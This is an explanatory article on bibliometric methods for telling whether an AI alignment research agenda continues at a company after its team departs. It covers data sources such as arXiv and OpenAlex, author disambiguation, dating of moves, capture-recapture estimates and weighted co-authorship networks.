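# Bibliometric methods for tracking whether an alignment research agenda continues after its team leaves

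## What it means for a research line to continue

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its boundaries are disputed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, uses the broader label "AI safety" for technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences, describes two communities that disagree on what "alignment" means. One works on deceptive or very capable future systems, and the other on present harms such as social bias.

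Much of the work on future systems happens inside companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the output of three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers often release their results first as preprints, which are papers posted on an open server such as arXiv before, or without, review by a journal or conference. A preprint gives a title, an abstract, authors, references and usually a byline affiliation, the employer printed beside each author's name. Bibliometrics is the statistical study of records like these. An analyst can use them to count papers, trace co-authorship and citations, or sort texts by the words they use.

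When a team leaves a company, outsiders often have little evidence of whether its research continues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI more capable than people, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. In late 2025, Arb Research wrote in its entry on OpenAI: "No named successor to Superalignment."

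Kokotajlo gave a headcount and Arb Research described an organization chart, so neither account shows what became of the research. The 16 people who remained could have kept every project going or dropped them all, and a company can continue a project without keeping the old team's name.

### People, problem and method

A research line, or agenda, is a series of studies that pursue one problem with related methods, whatever name it goes by. The *Methodology* page of Arb's review uses a looser test, under which similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may unite an agenda. While a team is intact, there is little need to choose between these criteria, because the same people work on the same problem in the same way. After a departure, the work may meet some of the criteria but not others.

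A team can move away from a method while keeping its members and its research problem. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's 2025 output includes a progress update from the company's interpretability team, which tries to work out what trained models are computing. The team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and announced that it was giving them lower priority. It continued to work on interpretability. Because a research line can change without anyone leaving, a change that follows a departure was not necessarily caused by it.

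Researchers can also take a problem with them when they move. Outside AI, *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008-2024)* (2026) looked at the most prolific researchers on OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map. Most of those who changed institution kept publishing on it, including three who took the topic from Heidelberg University to Norway, Denmark and Munich. The study suggests that those who stopped, including Pascal Neis, may have done so because their research was tied to the institution they left or because their duties had changed. The comparison follows only the researchers who moved, so finding out whether colleagues in Heidelberg kept up the topic would require separate data.

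There is some reason to expect alignment researchers to behave like the majority in that study. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measured how far authors' mix of topics shifted from one period to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. The medians in five subfields were mostly between 0.25 and 0.30, which the paper describes as a sign of stable interests. But these figures cover authors in general, not people who had just changed employer. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) fitted a straight line to each professor's output before a move, extended it past the move, and found that actual output mostly stayed close to the line. That result concerns only how much the professors published,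 and they could have kept up the pace on an entirely new subject.

So a list of researchers who moved is decent evidence about the organization they joined, but very poor evidence about the one they left. Histories of the field also tend to cover the new organization better than the old one. *Pathways to AGI* describes how a group of senior researchers left OpenAI between December 2020 and February 2021 to found Anthropic, and it credits the new company's interpretability work largely to Chris Olah and its research on scaling laws to Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. This is a useful account of where people went, but it does not test which of their former projects OpenAI kept.

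For these reasons, continuity needs a definition that does not depend on who does the work. A line continues at a named organization if someone there still works on its problem with its methods after the team leaves. If the definition required the same people, an organization that lost its whole team could never continue the line, however many successors it hired, and a researcher who left and took up a different subject would still count as evidence of continuity. Who does the work matters a great deal, but it belongs in the later description of how the line continued.

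Whether a line continues should be judged against its own earlier papers, not by its share of the field. If the field doubles in size, a line that publishes at a steady pace loses half its share even though its work continues. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) likewise defines a scientist's persistence relative to their own previous work, so that the measure does not fall automatically when the field moves on.

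### Five verdicts

The definition gives each organization one of five verdicts, which are stated in terms of movers, stayers and newcomers. Movers are earlier authors of the line who left the origin, stayers are earlier authors who remained, and newcomers are people who first appear on the line after the departure.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows for that organization after the departure |
|---|---|
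| Continued by the same people | New papers keep the problem and the methods, and at least half of them have a mover or a stayer among their authors |
| Continued by others | New papers keep the problem and the methods, but newcomers wrote more than half of them without any earlier author |
| Changed into something else | New papers keep the problem or the methods but not both, and shared authors or citations connect them to the line |
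| Ended | No new papers on the line appear over a period in which some should have, and there is good reason to think that outsiders would have seen them |
| Cannot be told | The evidence fits two or more of the other verdicts about equally well |

The threshold of one half is a convention. Anyone who uses it should report the actual share alongside the conclusion, since a lab where earlier authors appear on 45% of the papers differs little from one where they appear on 55%.

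A research line counts as "changed into something else" only if the work changes, not just its label. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replaced the heading "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment" because the reviewers thought a name should be acceptable to the people it covers. The heading still covered the same activity, adjusting a model by optimizing its output. An analyst who searched only for the old phrase would have concluded that the agenda had ended, when the reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 people were working on it full-time.

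"Ended" is the hardest conclusion to justify, because an analyst may find no later papers for other reasons. One is a company's publication policy. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022. In such cases the analyst should record "cannot be told". Another is the way the analyst groups papers. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) reports that when Boyack and Klavans grouped papers by which earlier works they cited together, about 44% of the resulting research fronts had no continuation in the next period. When analysts instead grouped papers by direct citations over at least ten years, most topics lasted for many years. Because the grouping method can affect whether a line appears to continue, an analyst should write down the line's problem and methods before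 looking at what came after the departure.

### An invented example: Lab A and Lab B

In a hypothetical example, eight authors at Lab A write 10 papers on one research line in two years. Five then move to Lab B and three stay. In the next two years, Lab A publishes 4 papers on the line and Lab B publishes 6.

The line has continued at both labs. Under the definition, a line can both move to a new lab and survive at the old one. Much of the confusion about departures probably comes from assuming that a line, like a person, can only be in one place.

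The same paper counts can support different conclusions. Lab A's output fell from 10 papers to 4, a drop of 60%. If no paper carries the names of both labs, total output on the line stayed at 10. Output per earlier author also changed little, from 10/8 = 1.25 papers before the departure to 4/3 ≈ 1.33 per author who stayed at Lab A and 6/5 = 1.2 per author who moved to Lab B. These ratios are crude, since newcomers may have done part of the work. The 60% drop is the better figure for judging whether Lab A still invests in the problem as it used to, and the unchanged total is better for judging whether the world lost the research.

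Paper counts do not show which kind of continuation took place. If stayers co-wrote at least two of Lab A's 4 papers, Lab A's research line is classed as "continued by the same people". If newcomers wrote all 4, it is classed as "continued by others", and the stayers have either moved to other work or stopped publishing.

Suppose instead that Lab A had published nothing after the departure. At the old rate per head, three stayers would produce 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 papers in two years, or about 1.9 a year. If papers appear independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the probability of seeing none in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the number expected. That probability is e^(−1.875), or about 15%, for one year and e^(−3.75), or about 2%, for two. One year without papers is therefore weak evidence that the stayers have stopped, while two years is fairly strong evidence and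 makes "ended" a reasonable label. The true probabilities are likely somewhat higher because papers bunch around conference deadlines and large joint projects. A lab may also continue its work for any length of time without releasing it.

### What bibliometrics has measured so far

Bibliometric work on AI safety has mostly counted papers by country and organization or mapped themes. In an early example, *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found a marked rise in activity from 2015, with interpretability as the largest source of growth. Their search was broad enough that the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" and "decision trees" were among the most common keywords. They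 warned that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that they had not read all the papers they counted.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, now publishes the largest counts of AI safety articles. *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's current tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles for the United States, a 21% share, which implies a total of about 56,000.

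The American share was 40% in the earliest of these editions and 30% in the next. Part of the fall is probably real, since ETO puts growth between 2019 and 2024 at 66% for the United States and 365% for China. But ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations, which can change a country's share even if nobody changes what they study. Better records can also change the count of one lab's papers before and after a departure.

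Counts on this scale are too coarse to track a single research line. The 10 papers from Lab A would make up about 0.02% of a corpus of 45,000, so the line could end without visibly changing any total. ETO itself also describes the definition as very broad, and the machine-learning classifier that applies it produces some false positives. The top ten companies by number of articles include the engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

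Other studies cover topics closer to alignment but do not measure continuity. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared companies with universities from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among the institutions behind it. Work on safety and reliability made up about 20% of corporate papers on generative AI (255 of 1,272) and about 14% of academic ones (438 of 3,140). A company could hold such a share steady for years while replacing every research line in it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped themes using terms that occur together in abstracts. *Mind the Gap!* built a network from 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This figure describes collaboration across a whole field, so a team could leave one company for another without changing it.

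Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published study that tests whether an alignment research line continued after its team left an organization. The nearest thing is in Arb's annual review. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers list active agendas with no public output that year separately from a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. For most agendas, they also asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything. This is close to the distinction between "cannot be told" and "ended", and it rests on better evidence than a paper count. But the reviewers redraw their categories every year, splitting some agendas and merging others. A single agenda also often spans several organizations, so it can stay off the Graveyard list because one group still pursues it, long after the company where it began has stopped.

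## Collecting the papers and dating the moves

No ready-made dataset exists for this question, so an analyst has to build two lists. One gives each paper's date, authors and byline affiliations, and the other shows when each author left the origin and where they went. To build them, the analyst chooses sources, finds the line's papers, identifies their authors, assigns employers and dates the moves. A research line usually has tens of papers, or at most a few hundred, so one person can check every entry by hand. Automatic tools built for millions of papers help to find candidates, but they make errors often enough to change the verdict on a small line.

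### What each source holds

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Titles, abstracts, author names and the date of every version | Most employers, which appear only in the PDF; anything nobody submitted |
| OpenAlex | Papers from many sources, with printed affiliations, matched institutions and citations | Papers that exist only on company websites; many affiliations |
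| Semantic Scholar | Papers, abstracts, author pages and citation links | Many affiliations; most blog posts |
| OpenReview | Submissions to many machine-learning conferences, and profiles where authors list their jobs by year | People who never made a profile; jobs they did not enter |
| Laboratory websites | Papers and grey literature that the laboratory chooses to show | Staff papers that the laboratory does not link to; pages it has removed |

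arXiv is the best source for dates. It stamps the first version of a preprint to the day, often months before a conference publishes the same paper. It is a poor source for employers, because submitters can add affiliations to the record but do not have to. Even arXiv's own statistics by institution draw on a contribution from Scopus, a commercial database, according to its *Submission Data FAQ*. COMET (2026), a project on open scholarly metadata, has trained a small language model to extract affiliations from arXiv papers and released the results for the whole server as of December 2025. This is probably the quickest way to get a first list of a lab's preprints. The project describes the model's performance as state of the art, but an average over all of arXiv says little about one young company, so a sample still needs checking against the PDFs.

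OpenAlex is a free database that combines records from Crossref, Microsoft's discontinued academic index, repositories such as arXiv and other sources. Relying on it alone could bias the results. Miura (2025), a user posting to the OpenAlex mailing list, calculated that about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers were missing, mostly from 2007 to 2021. For a team that left at the end of 2021, a gap like that would hide more papers from before the departure than from after it, so the agenda would seem to have continued more strongly than it did.

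Gaps in affiliations can have the opposite effect. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, checked more than 13 million journal articles. In the November 2025 release of OpenAlex, 84% of the articles from 2023 had an institution attached, but only 54% of those from 2025 did. If a lab published 10 such articles in each year, a search by institution would find about 8 and then about 5, which looks a lot like a team leaving. Jahn thinks the main cause is probably that publishers did not pass affiliations on to Crossref, so preprints may be less affected. Coverage also differed between releases, since 95% of the 2023 articles had an institution in the snapshot from two months earlier. An analyst should therefore take the "before" and "after" figures from the same dated snapshot and keep a copy of it.

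OpenAlex has since replaced the program that matches printed affiliations to institutions. According to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*, the version in use since 28 September 2026 names exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample, up from 73%. The remaining errors most often involve organizations without an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list that gives each institution an identifier. Under the old program, OpenAlex was also especially likely to miss organizations that joined the registry after April 2023. Departing researchers often start or join new organizations, so the database is most likely to fail at identifying where they went.

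Searching by institution can miss a lab's papers entirely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* combined OpenAlex with material from company websites and found that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. Anyone who had searched by institution for the later work of people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would have found nothing. A missing registry entry may have been the cause, but this is a guess. The remedy is to also search for the lab's name in the affiliations as the authors wrote them, which OpenAlex keeps even when it can't match them to an institution. Long author lists need a separate check, because OpenAlex keeps only the first 100 authors of a paper, according to its *Authorships* page. Few alignment papers have that many, but reports on large models often do.

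The PDFs are the most reliable record of the affiliations authors printed. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, used them because databases, including Semantic Scholar, sometimes lacked affiliations. They downloaded 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences and extracted the author details with GROBID. A language model then matched the 25,581 different affiliation strings to names in the ROR. It matched 22,408 of them with enough confidence, and these corresponded to 2,648 institutions, an average of more than eight spellings each. Automatic classifiers disagreed on whether 1,842 of the institutions were companies or universities. Four people settled those cases by looking at the papers and searching the web, which took about 35 hours, or a little over a minute per case. At that pace, checking a whole research line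 by hand is feasible.

Laboratory websites are the main source of grey literature, which is research released outside journals, conferences and preprint servers. A lab's main research page may not list all of it. Anthropic, for instance, publishes some of its alignment work only on a separate Alignment Science blog, and a program that reads just the main site's research page will miss it. Companies also reorganize their sites, so the analyst should save dated copies.

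### Searching for the line's papers

The review of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by Delaney and colleagues did not study departures, but it is a good model for the search itself. It had three inclusion rules:

- One of the companies published the paper on its website, or the first author listed that company as an affiliation.
- The paper came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- The paper was relevant to safe AI development, judging by its title and abstract and, in doubtful cases, the rest of the text.

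The reviewers read through posts on the companies' websites and wrote a program to collect arXiv papers that had safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then checked the program's results themselves.

Delaney and colleagues' code for searching arXiv contained an error that excluded relevant papers. Their original version counted 61 papers in eight research approaches. The corrected version of September 2024 has 80 papers in nine approaches, so the original missed 19 of the 80, or 24%. For studying continuity, the extra approach matters more than the percentage, because an approach with no papers looks like a research line that has ended, and here the absence seems to have been caused by the bug. They posted their code and data and kept the original version available, so readers can see how much the results changed.

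A study of a team's departure would need to change their first-author rule. Suppose a researcher who stayed at the company is the third of four authors on a paper led by a university student. The paper is evidence that somebody at the company still works on the problem, but the rule counts it only if the company also published it on its website. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* included any paper with at least one author from its chosen institutions and split the credit by headcount, so it would credit the company with a quarter of this paper. Splitting the credit this way cut the size of its sample by around two-fifths. An analyst following a small line of research can record every author and report the count under more than one rule.

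*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. Companies accounted for 383 of them, nearly five times the total of Delaney and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from scope. The later study covered five companies instead of three and 63 months instead of 31, and it included research on products already in use. It also counted research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. If researchers switched from papers to blog posts, their line of research would seem to end under the papers-only rule but continue under the later study's rule.

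Search terms can also miss relevant papers. The later study searched OpenAlex for papers with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, so it would not find a theoretical alignment paper without any of these words. A search based on the vocabulary of a line's old papers can miss newer ones, since the authors may have changed their vocabulary. It is safer to collect everything the earlier authors published after the departure, then read the papers to decide which belong to the line. That search cannot find papers written entirely by newcomers, so the analyst also needs to go through the output of the origin and each destination. Hiding names and dates during reading helps keep the analyst's expectations from affecting which papers are included.

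### Estimating how many papers both searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many papers both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a search of laboratory websites finds 60 papers on a line and a search of arXiv finds 50, with 40 papers on both lists. The website list then contains 40 of the 50 arXiv papers, or 80%. If those 50 are a fair sample of the whole line, the website list should contain about 80% of the whole line too, and the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. As a formula:

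N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of papers they share and N is the estimated total. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different papers, so about 5 are missing from both. With numbers this small the estimate is rough. Its standard error, by a standard formula, is about 3 papers, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to about 81.

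The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a paper's presence on one makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because companies tend to promote their most prominent papers everywhere. For example, suppose a line has 100 papers, 80 prominent and 20 obscure. If the website search finds 70% of the prominent papers and 20% of the obscure ones, and the arXiv search finds 60% and 10%, the lists will again have 60 and 50 papers on average, but they will now share 34. The formula then gives 88 papers, 12 too few. The error goes the other way if a lab puts some work on its blog instead of on arXiv, because the lists then overlap less than they would by chance and the estimate comes out too high.

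The overlap between two lists of papers is almost no evidence of how complete either one is if the lists share a source. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, for example, took some of its company papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset, so the two collections would overlap even if both missed many papers.

Capture-recapture also cannot estimate work that a lab never released, because such work cannot appear on either list. The 75 in the example therefore estimates only the public papers. Separate estimates are worth making for the periods before and after the departure. If the searches find 90% of a lab's public papers before the departure and 70% after it, the count falls by 22% even if the lab publishes at the same rate.

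### Telling authors apart

Author disambiguation is the task of deciding which bylines belong to the same person, since several people can share a name and one person can publish under several. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* page, its model uses name similarity, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. The model can mistakenly split one person's papers across several profiles or merge several people's papers into one.

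Splitting is the bigger danger in a study of departures, because a researcher who changes labs gets a new institution and often new co-authors, losing two of the signals that linked their papers. Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with Web of Science, a commercial database, in *The many faces of mobility*. Their algorithm also used affiliations to recognize authors, so they expected it to undercount people who move.

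A split makes one mover look like two people, an earlier author who stopped publishing and a newcomer at the destination. If this happens to a few members of a small team, the verdict for the destination can change from "continued by the same people" to "continued by others", even though nobody new has joined.

An author record can also merge different people. In *Significant errors in author information*, a 2026 thread on the OpenAlex mailing list, a user described an author record for a paper on metallic alloys that carried a proteomics researcher's ORCID. Errors like this can also look like mistakes about employers. OpenAlex's *AI curation guide* estimates that roughly four in five "wrong institution" complaints are about author identity. In those cases the affiliation is correct, but the paper belongs to someone else.

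ORCIDs would settle most cases of uncertain author identity if papers included them, but publishers supply OpenAlex with one for only about 30% of recent works. OpenAlex can also merge two bylines that have different ORCIDs if the names, institutions and co-authors are similar enough. In September 2026 it moved some older papers between profiles and merged profiles that shared an ORCID, so the same search can give different results before and after that date. For a team of ten or twenty people, it makes sense to start from each person's own publication list and use OpenAlex to look for omissions.

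### Assigning employers

An author can add an affiliation without leaving the old one. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues separated "migrants", who broke ties with their country of origin, from "travelers", who kept those ties and added another country. Among nearly 16 million authors who published between 2008 and 2015, only 3.7% were mobile in either sense, and 72.7% of those were travelers. The study tracked countries, so it would miss a move between two companies in San Francisco, but the distinction is just as useful for employers. An author who lists both Lab A and Lab B may have a part-time post or a visiting position, or may have finished the paper while changing jobs, so they count as a mover only once they have left Lab A.

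The analyst should therefore keep every affiliation an author lists. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* kept one per author, prioritizing the institutions in the study. That is reasonable for comparing companies with universities, but here it would discard some of the best evidence that someone was between jobs.

Some fellowship programs, such as MATS, pair early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, and Anthropic runs its own fellows program. These programs also complicate affiliations, because fellows may list the program, the lab, their university or nothing. A reasonable rule is to code fellows separately from staff, and to credit their paper to a lab only if one of the lab's employees is also an author. Otherwise a lab could appear to continue an agenda when it funded the work but none of its staff took part.

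The organizations can also change. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI group, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers before the merger and Google DeepMind's afterward. This is sensible, but a line of research that began at Google Brain would seem to start at Google DeepMind in 2023, even though nobody had changed jobs.

### Dating each move

Bibliometric studies usually infer moves from bylines. *A Bibliometric Approach to Tracking International Scientific Migration* (Moed and Halevi, 2014) treats each Scopus author profile as a researcher, counts a researcher as active in any year they published, and counts them as a migrant if their country of work changes from one paper to a later one. These definitions made it possible to study about 100,000 authors across 17 countries. However, someone who publishes nothing for a year counts as inactive,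 and a move does not show up until the researcher's next paper.

Different careers can also leave identical publication records. Moed and Halevi give the example of two students who earn a PhD abroad and then return home. One had also done a master's degree abroad, while the other had done it at home. Because both first published during the PhD, their bylines show a foreign institution first and a home institution later.

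The problem is more serious when the question is whether a lab kept a research line going. Consider three researchers whose papers list Lab A in 2023 and Lab B in 2025:

- Ana moved directly from Lab A to Lab B in January 2024.
- Ben left Lab A in the middle of 2023 and worked independently for a year before joining Lab B.
- Chloe stayed at Lab A until December 2024, working on a project that it never published.

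Their bylines are the same, but only Chloe's career shows that Lab A still had someone on the problem in 2024.

Papers also appear late. If an author leaves Lab A in May and the team posts its paper in September, the paper comes after the departure but reports work from before it. The byline may give the old employer, the new one or both, sometimes with a footnote on where the author did the work. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues could date moves only to the year, and they note that slow publication makes a move show up later than it happened. OpenAlex's field for an author's last known institution also lags. According to schema notes from the Academic Observatory, it comes from the most recent paper with an affiliation, so it shows the old employer until a paper from the new one comes out.

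This lag can make a line that has stopped seem to continue. In the earlier example, Lab A published 4 papers in the two years after the departure. Suppose 2 of them appeared within three months and had movers among their authors. Those 2 most likely report old work, which leaves only 2 papers as evidence that Lab A kept going. An analyst can treat the first six months after a departure as a transition period, date papers by their first arXiv version, and report the results with and without the papers from that period. Six months is only a guess at how long a finished project takes to appear, so the analyst should also try three and twelve months. If the verdict depends on the choice, it should be "cannot be told".

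Biographical records date moves better than bylines because they describe the job directly and don't depend on a paper coming out. OpenReview profiles give start and end years, since conferences use them to find conflicts of interest between authors and reviewers. Personal websites and LinkedIn pages often give the month, and senior researchers tend to announce departures publicly. There is some evidence that these records catch moves that bylines miss. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues report that their results were similar to those from ORCID, where researchers can list their own jobs, but that ORCID showed a higher share of mobile researchers.

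Moed and Halevi likewise recommend combining bylines with CVs or surveys, although they estimated error rates below 10% for large groups. Those rates can't be assumed for a departing team, which is much smaller. If five people leave, one wrong date affects a fifth of the movers.

People often write their own biographical records, update them late and leave out short jobs, so analysts should record a move as an interval rather than a single day. The interval runs from the person's last recorded date at the old organization to their first recorded date at the new one. If someone's last record at Lab A is from 3 March and their first at Lab B is from 10 June, the dates alone cannot show where they were working when a paper appeared in April. The analyst then has to look for a footnote in the paper or ask the author.

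## Tracing a team through co-authorship

After collecting the papers and dating the moves, an analyst checks who kept writing with whom. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. If a team moves as a group, its members should still be linked by papers published under the new employer's name. If the team scatters, most of those links should be missing from later papers.

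### How papers become links

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built co-authorship networks from databases of papers in physics, biomedicine and computer science. His program added a point for each new author and linked every pair of authors on each paper. A paper with n authors therefore links n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 authors and 5,050 for 101.

Treating all co-authorship links as equal is misleading, because people on a long author list may barely know each other. Newman (2001), in *Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality*, gives the example of a physics paper with 1,000 authors, which creates 499,500 links between pairs who are unlikely to all know each other. When he ranked physicists by their average distance from everyone else in the network, those at the top were always experimentalists, who work in large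 groups.

He dealt with this by giving each link a weight. The strength of the tie between authors i and j is a sum over the papers they wrote together:

w(i, j) = Σ 1/(n − 1)

Each paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the strength of the tie between any two of them, on the assumption that an author divides their time equally among the n − 1 co-authors. Newman calls this a rough approximation. In his worked example, two people co-author three papers, which have four, two and three authors, so the strength of their tie is 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6, or about 1.83. With these weights, the number of collaborators no longer predicted how well connected a researcher was. The fifth best connected of about 8,000 researchers in high-energy theory had only three collaborators in the database.

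Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, define the same weight but justify it differently. They argue that writing a paper with 5 other people should count as much as writing one with 500. They divide by n − 1 instead of n because nobody is their own co-author.

A 2026 forum study of AI safety papers by PhD students at Columbia University uses 1/√(n − 1) and calls it Newman's weighting. The name seems to be a mistake. Newman's equation has no square root, and neither does the version in standard software, NetworkX's *collaboration_weighted_projected_graph*. The difference is large for long author lists:

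| Weight of each link | Link on a 5-author paper | Link on a 101-author paper | One author's total, 5-author paper | One author's total, 101-author paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Newman's weight gives each author a total of 1 from a paper, however many people wrote it. The square-root version gives someone on the 101-author paper five times as much as someone on the 5-author paper. This could be reasonable if an analyst thinks big projects create more contact overall, but it only partly corrects for long author lists.

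Under Newman's weighting, papers with more authors still count for more. The links from a paper with n authors add up to n/2, which is 2.5 for 5 authors and 50.5 for 101. *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016) points out that Newman's division by n − 1 is one of several possible schemes. Dividing by the number of author pairs instead makes every paper count the same, with each link weighing 1/10 on the 5-author paper and 1/5,050 on the 101-author paper.

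Newman's weight makes it easy to calculate what share of a person's collaboration is with old colleagues after a departure, because the weights of a person's links add up to the number of papers they co-wrote. Suppose a stayer at Lab A co-writes two papers after the departure. One has five authors, including two other stayers, and the other has only newcomers as co-authors. The stayer's links to old colleagues weigh 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 out of a total of 2, or 25%. If the share was 80% before the departure, this person now works in a mostly new group.

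### Comparing the team before and after

The analyst needs separate co-authorship networks for the periods before and after the departure, and the two periods should be equally long. Newman restricted his data to five years, partly because networks change as people enter and leave a profession. In a network that pooled ten years of papers, everyone who moved from Lab A to Lab B would connect the two labs, even if the labs never worked together.

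Some links will disappear simply because the team has split. The eight authors in the Lab A example form 28 pairs: 10 between two movers, 3 between two stayers and 15 between a mover and a stayer. If all eight had written with each other before the split, and each group then carried on separately, 15 of the 28 links (54%) would disappear even though nobody had changed subject.

A simpler comparison uses the lists of authors and ignores the links. The overlap between two groups, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of people in both groups divided by the number of distinct people in either. Suppose Lab A's later papers on the line have 10 authors, including the 3 stayers, and Lab B's have 12, including the 5 movers. The overlap of each group with the old team of eight is:

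- Lab A: 3 / (8 + 10 − 3) = 3/15 = 0.20
- Lab B: 5 / (8 + 12 − 5) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

Lab B's group looks more like the old team mostly because five people left and three stayed. Even with no newcomers, Lab A's overlap could not have been higher than 3/8 = 0.375. Hiring also lowers the overlap. If Lab A assigned ten more people to this research, its overlap would drop to 3/25 = 0.12, although the lab would be investing more in the problem.

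The overlap depends only on names, so it is evidence of where the people went, not of whether they kept working on the problem. If the same ten people at Lab A had spent those two years on image generation, their group's overlap with the old team would still be 0.20. Keeping only papers on the research line prevents this error, but then the evidence that the line continued comes from reading those papers. Once that is established, the network helps determine whether the line was "continued by the same people" or "continued by others".

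### Comparing a network with chance

To judge whether an overlap or a share of links is high, an analyst can compare it with what chance would produce, using randomized networks as a baseline. The analyst scrambles some feature of the real network many times, recalculates the measure each time, and checks how often the result equals or exceeds the real value.

The largest example in this field is *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller's (2025) study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reduced these to 11,831 with a keyword search. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

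Of the links between these authors, 83.1% stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety alone and 68.2% for ethics alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities counts against each of them but only once in the total. The three figures fit together exactly if every author in the calculation is classed as either safety or ethics. That suggests the calculation either left out the 2,328 mixed authors, who are 51% of the network, or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, 83.1% describes only the more specialized half of the field.

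Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomized network, generating 1,000 versions of each. In one, they kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. The real share of within-community links was far above both baselines (p well below 0.01). By a rough calculation, about 51% of links would fall within a community if the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors paired up at random.

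They then removed the authors with the most links and measured again. The within-community share rose to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400. So the finding does not depend on a few prolific specialists, and if anything, the best-connected people were linking the communities to each other.

Other results in the study are weaker when compared with the baseline. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. When Roytburg and Miller removed the top 100 authors, the figure fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of randomized network, which weakens their interpretation of the drop as a sign of unusual fragility. The evidence on distance is mixed. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, against 21.5% with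 shuffled labels, but pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be that close, at 15.0%.

The same kind of test can show whether a team stayed together after it moved. Suppose Lab B has 100 authors in the two years after the departure, and 5% of all possible pairs among them have written a paper together. The five movers form 10 pairs. If the analyst repeatedly assigns the label "mover" to five of the 100 authors at random, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 pairs will have written together. An actual count of 8 would clearly show that the team stayed together, while a count of 0 or 1 would mean that it had split up.

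Shuffling author names among the papers gives a better baseline for judging whether a team is unusually close-knit than rewiring the co-authorship links. The shuffle keeps the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers by each author. A paper with five authors creates ten links at once, so real networks are full of tight clusters. Rewiring breaks these clusters up, which would make almost any real team look unusually close-knit by comparison.

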